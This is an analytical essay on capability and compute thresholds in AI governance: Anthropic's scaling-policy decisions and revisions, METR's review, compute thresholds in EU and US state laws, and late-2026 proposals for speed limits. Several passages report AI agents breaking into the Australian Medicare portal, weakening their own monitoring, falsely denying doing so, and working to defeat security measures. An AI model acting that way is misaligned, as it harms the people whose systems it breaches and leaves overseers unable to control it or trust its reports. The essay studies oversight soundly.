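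For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For automated AI research, it thinks every developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a powerful state or the developer's own chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plans are more modest and include ambitious research on security, logs of all critical development work, tests of the models' values and behaviour, and risk reports that outside experts review.

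The two lists date from February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy. Anthropic had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now says of the items on the industry list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful companies stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened.

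The other two frameworks have similar exceptions. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must disclose the change publicly. Google DeepMind says its adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt them.

This reasoning is stronger for pauses than for most other safeguards. A company that pauses for a year may lose its lead, but one that filters requests for help with viruses loses only a few customers. The exceptions also weaken the promises most under intense competition, when the public may need them most.

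### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 and used the safeguards of its third safety level for the first time. The threshold for this level was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled out this ability for every earlier model. It said it could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4, though it had not concluded that the model had the ability.

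Part of the evidence came from a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those who used the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. But someone with a good plan may still be unable to make a weapon. Hong and colleagues ran a laboratory trial that summer with models from the same period. AI gave novices no significant advantage, although the result was too imprecise to rule out a large one. The model may therefore have been below the threshold, but nobody could have been confident of that in May.

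Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of that month, then in force, set out how to handle this uncertainty. The company could release a model with only the older safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise it needed the stronger safeguards and a further assessment to confirm that they were enough. Like strong precaution, the rule required proof of safety, but a lack of proof led to a set of filters rather than a ban.

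The new safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block help with these weapons. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the servers that held the model, so that stealing it would take longer. The main drawback for users was that the classifiers might occasionally block a legitimate question about biology.

This decision is fairly good evidence that a threshold can change a company's behaviour before any harm occurs. OpenAI made a similar decision that July, when it applied its stronger biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The two decisions are weaker evidence that companies would adopt expensive safeguards. Both companies could keep selling their products, so neither decision tested whether a company would give up much of its revenue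 because it could not rule out a dangerous capability.

### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's decision of November 2026 concerned the threshold for automated AI research. That threshold is met if a model can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, partly because of automation.

Doubling the pace of progress means making as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise make in two. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, the yearly gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9). To count as a doubling, the new pace must be twice the rate the company would expect without much help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed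 much.

AI doesn't have to account for the whole increase, as long as automation plausibly explains a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. The company can also meet the threshold if it observes or expects the doubling.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) traces how Anthropic's account changed in the documents it filed before selling shares to the public. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, basing this on the progress it expected from later models and on how fast its work was advancing overall, not on the performance of its existing models.

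The day before, the company's safety report on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had said the model did not meet the threshold, though this was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision, and the filing doesn't say which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

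### METR's criticism of the August risk report

Three months earlier, Anthropic had said in its public risk report that the speed-up from AI was less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and thought the public version understated the acceleration. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

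The criticism is fair. With a threshold of two, 1.97 and 1.2 are very different results, but the public wording could have described either, so readers could not tell how close the company was to its own limit.

Some evidence also supports Anthropic. Brinsa reports that the company thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by July. The public report was therefore probably right that the company was below the threshold, but misleading about how close it was.

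### Why acting on expectation matters

A company that waits for a measured doubling will act late. Suppose AI starts to double the pace of research in January, but the effect doesn't appear in the scores of finished models until July. If better security takes nine months to build, a company that waits for the scores will have it the following April, 15 months after the acceleration began. In that time, research will have advanced as far as it would have in 30 months at the old pace. A company that correctly forecasts the acceleration and starts work in January will have the security in October, after the equivalent of 18 months of progress.

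Acting when a company expects to cross a capability threshold fits the case for governing in advance better than waiting until it observes the crossing, particularly for a danger that grows faster once it has started. But it also weakens one of the main attractions of if-then commitments, that tests would replace forecasts, because a forecast then triggers the commitment.

A company's expectations are harder for outsiders to check than a test they can repeat. According to Zinner, Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models, along with other evidence, from METR's separate assessment of Anthropic's acceleration. The public therefore knows what Anthropic decided but doesn't know enough to tell whether the decision was right.

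The rule also allows early action more than it requires it. A company that would rather not act can say it expects slower progress, and nobody could prove it was being dishonest. Anthropic could make such dishonesty harder by giving its forecasts to an outside reviewer in advance. If it predicted a small improvement for each of three models and all three improved much more, the reviewer would have reason to distrust the fourth forecast.

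### What the threshold led to

When this threshold is met, the policy calls for the security research, logging, testing and outside review in Anthropic's own plans, but doesn't require the company to stop anything. Some of this work was already under way. For instance, Anthropic had promised to get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this goal for its biological weapons filters on 6 October, almost three months ahead of schedule and a month before it declared the threshold met. Safeguards can therefore be ready in time if work on them starts well before the threshold is met.

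Anthropic took larger, voluntary steps on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued.

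Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will wait 14 days before using a new model to help build later ones, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He wants to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely, and in the same essay he proposes legislation to make other companies slow down too.

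The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose judgments Li Gan used, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of the delay. This is unsurprising, because competitors keep training and Anthropic continues its own smaller experiments.

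Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views can be right, because Anthropic may lose much of its lead while the field hardly slows. The company gave this problem as its reason for no longer promising to act alone.

But the delay was meant mainly to allow time for safety work. If six weeks of that work stops a foreign government from stealing the model, the benefit could be far greater than that of three days' extra warning. In Li Gan's model, too, the value of a pause comes mainly from the safety work done during it. Anthropic has given no measure of how much safer the six weeks will make its next model, so it is too early to say whether the delay was worthwhile.

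The 14-day wait addresses a different danger, that a flawed model could influence its successors before anyone notices the flaw. Two weeks is probably enough time to run existing tests, but it may be too short to discover an unexpected problem, since OpenAI took about two months to find out that one of its agents had broken into the Australian Medicare portal.

It is also unclear how much the threshold influenced these steps. They came less than three weeks after Anthropic declared the threshold met, but none is among the safeguards that the policy requires at that threshold. The essay attributes the delay to a decision to require a higher standard of security and alignment for the next generation of models. Anthropic (2026) had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. It could therefore do more than it had promised, but it can also end the delay whenever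 it likes.

### Different thresholds and vague wording

Mengesha and colleagues object that thresholds differ substantially between developers and that nobody can reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. For example, if automation doubled a company's pace of AI progress, the company would meet Anthropic's threshold for AI research. It would be far below OpenAI's higher threshold, which is five times the 2024 pace, though it might well have passed OpenAI's lower one. It would meet Google DeepMind's threshold only if doubling counts as "substantially" faster.

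Different thresholds may be useful, because nobody knows the right one and people may learn more from three attempts than from one. But the differences make companies hard to compare, and they let a company choose a threshold that it doesn't expect to reach soon. In October, Google DeepMind said that it saw no significant acceleration, and a month later Anthropic declared its threshold met. Outsiders couldn't tell how much of this difference came from the companies' research and how much from their definitions.

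The wording is also vague, with terms such as "significantly help" and "plausible" where a trigger needs to be precise. Five days before Anthropic's decision became public, METR's staff could say only that the company had plausibly crossed the threshold by July. The next day, Cotra read METR's newer evidence alongside the policy and judged that the company had already crossed it.

Anthropic replies that AI is developing too fast for anyone to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It therefore asks developers for a strong argument that their models are safe, rather than a particular test score. It admits that developers may differ widely on what counts as a good argument.

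Anthropic's experience partly supports this reply. One of its earlier thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Its tests could no longer settle the question. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so the doubt led to some extra scrutiny.

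However, flexible wording is a better reason to use judgement than to leave all of it to the developer. Courts routinely apply vague standards such as "reasonable care", and a judge or jury, rather than the defendant, decides whether the standard was met.

### Rules that change as models approach them

Two weeks after that decision, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new version drops the threshold for entry-level research, which the company could barely rule out having reached. The retreat was partial, because the main duty attached to the old threshold was to explain how the company had dealt with the danger of misaligned models, and its regular risk reports now have to cover that.

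In 2024 Anthropic found that it had finished a set of tests three days later than its policy allowed. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that rushed tests would be worse. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, it made what it called a minor revision, which narrowed the security standard that the model would have to meet. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats Anthropic had to guard against, and the revision extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised.

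The definition of doubling also changed. The February 2026 text could have meant that AI had doubled either researchers' productivity or the rate of progress. In April Anthropic chose the second meaning, which it said it had intended all along. That threshold is much harder to reach, because METR and Cotra estimate that researchers would have to become several times as productive to double the rate of progress.

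None of these changes proves bad faith. Officials relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA as they learned more, and most people now think the officials were right. Anthropic describes its policy as a living document, publishes every change and has tightened some rules too. In April 2026, for instance, it authorized the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, to ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports.

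Still, the recombinant DNA rules loosened because millions of experiments had gone well. A company that relaxes a standard days before a model has to meet it has no comparable record, even if the change is sensible. One remedy would be to delay any relaxation by six months while letting stricter rules apply immediately. Anthropic's policy has no such delay, and the company may publish a change on the day it takes effect.

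### Companies as judges of their own models

The people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold usually work for the company that wants to sell it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on each risk report and decide how to respond to it. The board and the trust have to approve a report only if the company relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous.

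The threshold for automated research is especially awkward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's filing to mean that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. On this reading, the ability that calls for the strictest safeguards is also the one the company most wants to achieve. The company also has some reason to admit that it has reached the threshold, since investors may be pleased to hear that research is speeding up. But making an announcement that attracts money and requires no pause is not a hard test of its honesty.

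How much outside review helps depends on its terms. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redact any part of it. Anthropic used neither right, and the reviewers, who work at METR, changed none of their conclusions. But if the company had vetoed the review, readers might never have known it existed. METR's November reviews had better terms, because METR could at least disclose any redactions.

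Anthropic's policy now sets fairly high standards for reviewers. They may have no financial interest in the company, their income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies, and the trust must approve them. At least 200 employees also see each unredacted report and can object if the public version is misleading. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of these reports but now, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with revealing alarming information that it had no duty to disclose.

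The November decision exposed a gap in these rules. Outside review of a heavily redacted report is required only if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research. Anthropic has now met that threshold through expected progress, without saying that any particular model crosses it. The company's plans for the threshold also promise outside review, so the next report should get one, but Anthropic could argue that the more detailed rule on redacted reports doesn't require it.

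Reviewers can criticise a decision but can't reverse it. Mengesha and colleagues think commercial pressure tends to defeat voluntary restraint unless governments can verify and enforce the companies' promises. Anthropic's delay is a small counterexample, since the company accepted a real cost that nobody had imposed. But it is only one company, and Anthropic itself thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough.

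## Thresholds in law and in proposals for law

Governments now decide some of what AI companies used to decide alone, starting with which developers have legal duties. The European Union and three American states help determine this by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The duties above the threshold are mostly to test, document and report. Several proposals from late 2026 would add emergency shutdowns and limits on research, so a misplaced threshold would have much more serious consequences.

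### Why legislators chose compute

A legislator who wants rules for dangerous models has to describe those models before anyone has tested them. Compute is useful for this because a developer plans it months ahead, when it rents or builds the data center, and can measure it during training. The company that owns the computers can often check the figure. A test of a model's hacking ability can't be run until the model exists, and the result depends on the tester's skill.

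A compute threshold also exempts most small developers. Training on the scale these laws cover costs tens of millions of dollars or more, so a university, or a start-up that adapts an existing model, usually stays far below the threshold. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds for this reason, as the best tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation.

### Counting the operations

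Developers can estimate training compute with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. To process a token, the model does two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter.

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 9 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 200 billion × 9 trillion = 1.08 × 10^25 operations, which is 8% above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The American states use 10^26, which the same model would reach only with about 83 trillion tokens. If the developer had stopped at 8.3 trillion tokens, the model would have been just under the EU's threshold, and users would hardly have noticed the difference.

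Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction belongs in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. Mistakenly counting all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25, well above the threshold.

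### From a revoked order to four laws

The 10^26 threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers of models above that level to tell the federal government about their training plans, security and safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but states kept the number. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois threshold matches the one in the order.

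The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and it must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

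These duties began in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned other parts of the Act, such as the rules for high-risk uses, which they would delay. Ansari (2026) reports in *Beyond Training* that the threshold was still in force in September.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets two thresholds, one for training compute and one for revenue. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. A developer that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The text, which AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025)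 reproduces, includes fines only for these large developers, so a smaller developer faces no fine under the act for ignoring its duties.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments with legislators. The amended act drops the ban and follows California's approach. It takes effect in January 2027 and provides for an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

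Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed the third state law on 6 July 2026, as WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the law closely follows the other two. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit, the first such requirement in the United States, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer or being paid based on their findings.

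| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Company size | No test | Over $500 million in revenue for the fuller duties | As in California | As in California |
| Main duties above the threshold | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the model | Publish and follow a safety framework | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly audit |
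| Deadline for reporting an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Starts January 2027 | Starts January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

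The Illinois penalties and starting date come from a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, California's largest fine is 0.2% of that revenue. California can fine a company for breaking the framework that the company itself wrote, so a company can lower its risk of a fine by promising less.

### What counts as an incident

Much of the incident reporting in the American laws starts only after somebody is hurt, although the laws are meant to give early warning. Under SB 53, the theft of a model or a loss of control over one counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, which counts without an injury if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Illinois defines critical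 safety incidents the same way.

The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report it to California. The two cases in which OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring come closer to requiring a report, particularly the one in which an agent falsely denied doing so. But OpenAI could argue that neither case showed a greater risk of catastrophe. A legislator who wants evidence before a disaster would do better to require a report whenever an agent breaks into a system without permission, even if nobody is hurt.

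### The reasons the laws give

None of these laws treats a large number of operations as dangerous in itself. The introduction to the EU's Act describes compute as an approximation for capability. The Act also addresses reach, because a flaw in one widely used model can spread to every product built on it. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That standard rises as the most advanced models improve, but the threshold of 10^25 operations stays the same until the Commission changes it.

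In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislators were concerned that, without care, advanced AI could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. They also wanted more evidence, and did not want to burden smaller companies behind the frontier. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the law as a response to the dilemma between acting too soon and too late. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check it. This is close to the process regulation that Casper and colleagues recommend.

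In September 2025, California's official case for governing AI rested on findings about what AI might be able to do. Governor Newsom's order of September 2026, *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), relies instead on what people and AI agents have reportedly done. It cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that worked to defeat companies' security measures. These incidents make the case stronger, though an attempt to make a weapon with AI doesn't show that AI was much help.

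The Illinois act goes straight from its title to its definitions. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who promoted the bill, described its aim as "putting responsible safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*. That is a reason to act in advance, but it doesn't explain why the threshold should be 10^26. In New York, Hochul emphasised a common standard with California while the federal government failed to act. Consistency is a good reason to copy another state's number, but it isn't evidence that the number was right.

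### Hooker's critique and the first-filter defense

The computer scientist Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, questions whether a model's risk changes at some level of compute, because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and keeps changing. Better data, better training methods and tools such as search can all make a model more capable with little extra compute, and newer small models often outperform older large ones. She considers the existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. If governments do use thresholds, she would prefer ones that are updated as the field changes and are used with other measures of risk.

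A fixed number can also go out of date quickly. If methods become about three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, an ability that takes slightly more than 10^26 operations today will take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year, below the American threshold. After three years it will take about 3.7 × 10^24, below the EU's.

A fixed threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have passed 10^26. If the threshold were instead a tenth of the largest training run so far, it would cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year, which would be much easier to supervise. But if the largest run grows fourfold a year, a model that set the record would fall below the threshold after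 about 20 months, even though it would be no safer than before.

In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy but defend it as a first filter. They would use it to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then use later tests to determine what safeguards those models need. They argue that compute suits this role because it correlates with capability, and because officials can know it early, measure it cheaply and verify it from outside.

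Suppose that 5 of 1,000 models are dangerous and a thorough test costs $1 million. Testing every model would cost $1 billion. If 50 models exceed a compute threshold, including four of the dangerous ones, testing those 50 would cost $50 million. The threshold misses one dangerous model, which is a serious failure, but a regulator who spent the same $50 million testing randomly chosen models would probably miss more. If the law banned every model above the threshold instead of requiring tests, it would ban 46 harmless models.

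Heim and Koessler's defense is therefore convincing for the laws now in force, which mostly require tests and reports. Hooker's critique is more persuasive against anyone who treats a low number of operations as a sign of safety. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, takes a similar middle position. As Ansari describes it, the paper supports thresholds as a practical device but also calls for capability tests and monitoring after release. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission that Heim co-wrote, examines how to measure cumulative compute and update the EU's figure.

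Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* warns that developers might also train with less compute to avoid the rules. How many will do so depends on what the rules require. Few companies would weaken a product worth billions of dollars to avoid publishing a safety report, but many might if crossing the threshold meant a year's delay.

The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can adopt them. If methods are improving as fast as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a delay of even one year would leave California's threshold well out of date.

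### Computation spent when people use a model

Training thresholds do not count the computation used to run a model, which is one source of the gains after training that Goemans and colleagues describe. Ansari points out that this is true of both the EU's threshold and the one in the revoked American order. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in a model that makes many attempts, and the second model would fall below every threshold in the table.

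A law can't fix this by adding the computation used to run the model to the same total. Producing text takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If somebody has the 200-billion-parameter model try a problem 1,000 times and write 10,000 tokens each time, that takes about 4 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of what training took. Yet those 1,000 attempts might allow a cyberattack to succeed that would otherwise have failed, while a popular chatbot could use far more computation answering millions of harmless questions.

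Regulators would have to look at who is using a model and for what. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI use, and found that big providers already run the underlying technology for fifteen of them. That makes regulating use practical, at least for models on a company's own servers. But Ansari found none of the twenty adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and a provider's controls don't apply to a model that someone has downloaded. Checking individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than counting the operations in a training run. Ansari concludes that training thresholds remain useful for an initial screen but are not enough by themselves.

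### Capability, revenue or spending instead

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked whether regulation should depend on a system's cost and computation or on its actual risks. A capability threshold is more closely tied to those risks. But a developer wouldn't know whether the law applied until it had trained and tested the model, and a developer that tested it poorly might never find out.

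SB 53 uses compute to decide which models it covers, then requires large developers to define capability thresholds in their published frameworks. For the yearly review, the Department of Technology must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. All three criteria favor simple measures such as compute and revenue over capability.

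A revenue threshold is easy to check but can miss a well-funded start-up. A company that has raised $5 billion and sells nothing could train one of the world's most powerful models without California requiring it to publish a safety framework. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may also pose catastrophic risks in future, and that another law may then be necessary.

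A threshold based on spending would cover that start-up. SB 1047 would have combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost of more than $100 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. But if hardware improves by a factor of 1.5 each year, $100 million will pay for about 7.6 times as many operations after five years, so increasingly powerful models would fall below a threshold based on cost alone.

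Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that the law should cover companies rather than individual models, such as companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Their proposal has become more attractive since Anthropic declared in November that it had met its threshold for automated research. Anthropic based that decision on the direction of its research as a whole, which a law that counts the operations used to train each model has no obvious way to take into account. The weakness of a company threshold is that a small group could still do great harm with a downloaded model.

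The best choice is probably to combine the tests so that the law covers any developer that meets one of them, rather than only those that meet all of them, as in SB 1047. This would cover more companies that are harmless, which is tolerable if the initial duty is light.

### Proposals from late 2026

Three proposals from November and December 2026 would do much more than require reports. Amodei's outline for federal legislation has five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and powers to control the pace of frontier AI development. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) proposes mandatory government tests for the most advanced models and graduated limits on AI that does research autonomously. California's recommendations, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s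 nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would let the state set standards, shut models down and cap self-improvement.

| | Trigger | Who decides | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A developer works at the frontier; a new model is much stronger than the last | Government, informed by outside testers and evaluators inside companies | Assessments and audits; a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before the model helps build the next; power to block risky training |
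| Microsoft | A model defines the frontier; AI research becomes more autonomous | Governments, working with industry and independent testers | Government tests before release; stronger safeguards, then limits on computing power or more public control |
| California's recommendations | Baseline standards for all AI companies; an emergency; recursive self-improvement | The state, with independent testers | Testing at every stage; immediate shutdown; a cap on developing and using self-improvement |

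The triggers still need much work. Microsoft's term "frontier-defining" would need a definition that officials could apply. If the definition covered only models that set a new record, a competitor could release a model that matched the record six months later and avoid the government's test. That may be acceptable for a model that stays on the company's own servers, if tests of the earlier model showed what safeguards such a model needs. It would be much riskier for a model that anyone can download.

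California's recommendations describe recursive self-improvement as AI that designs its own successor without human input. Read literally, that description would not cover a company that had an employee approve each step, even if the employee understood very little of what the AI had done. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, would be crossed much earlier, while people were still heavily involved. A cap is more useful at that stage because the people implementing it still understand the research.

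Baseline standards for "all AI companies" would also lose one of the main attractions of SB 53, which is that it spares small developers. It might be reasonable to require a firm of ten people to be able to switch off its own models, but probably not to undergo independent testing at every stage of training.

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would be four to six times as long as Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days. If a company produced a much stronger model every four months, it would be unable to use the new model for half to three-quarters of each cycle, though it could keep using the old one. How much this would slow the company's research depends on how much better the new model is at research, and so does the danger of a flawed model shaping its successor.

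An earlier Anthropic proposal used a risk threshold. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), Politico obtained a confidential draft in which the government would block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 uses the same figures to define a catastrophe. They impose little burden as a trigger for a reporting duty, but they are hard to apply as a condition for blocking a model, because somebody has to show in advance that the model threatens that much harm.

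Microsoft also proposes that legislators give officials powers now that they can use if other dangerous capabilities appear. Of the ideas in the three proposals, this is the most useful for shortening the response time, because even a fast law takes about a year. It also gives officials a lot of discretion. A legislature could limit that discretion by requiring officials to publish their reasons for each restriction, and by ending each restriction after a few months unless officials renew it.

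California is moving fastest. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised quick action on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). On 7 December, state legislators introduced several bills, including Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes its main provisions as limits on the share of computing power that companies may use for AI research, minimum spending on safety, and a delay before new models can assist in research. The act could lead to full speed limits, which the government would adjust over time. Another bill, SB 11, would impose a moratorium.

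Becker's bill would ration the computing power used for research, whereas SB 53 only counts operations to decide who must report. Mowshowitz endorses the bill but would not have done so a year earlier, for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. In Li Gan's model, this kind of rationing increased danger when safety research achieved little, which is a more specific reason for caution.

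Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and their leaders want AI legislation. But Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House could still be unreceptive to a bill.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's ideas have had little support outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that companies bend regulation to their own advantage, usually at the expense of competitors or the public. Sacks had already accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" in October 2025.

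The economic reasoning behind the charge is sound. Suppose that audits, outside tests and lawyers cost any developer $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.02% for one with $50 billion. Large companies can also influence how officials define the tests, and Anthropic has already brought in evaluators of the kind it wants the law to require. Microsoft's proposal would require cloud providers to check who is buying large amounts of computing power. Microsoft, itself a huge cloud provider, could bear that cost more easily than a small one.

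The charge is much weaker against the speed limits, because they would hold back the leading companies the most. A company far behind the frontier loses nothing if the law blocks a training run it can't afford, and it gains time to catch up. SB 53 likewise uses a revenue test to exempt most potential competitors from its heaviest duties. However, a company that has just taken the lead might welcome a rule that slows everyone down, and Anthropic is well placed to gain from one.

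A company's motives for supporting a rule don't determine whether the rule is good, since even an honest company can support one that happens to protect it. A more informative test is whether each duty would still make sense if a competitor had proposed it. Mandatory incident reports pass this test fairly easily. A licence that only five companies could obtain would not pass unless the danger were severe and less burdensome measures had failed. The draft that Politico obtained suggests a different kind of regulatory capture, in which a company helps to set a threshold so high that the law almost never applies.

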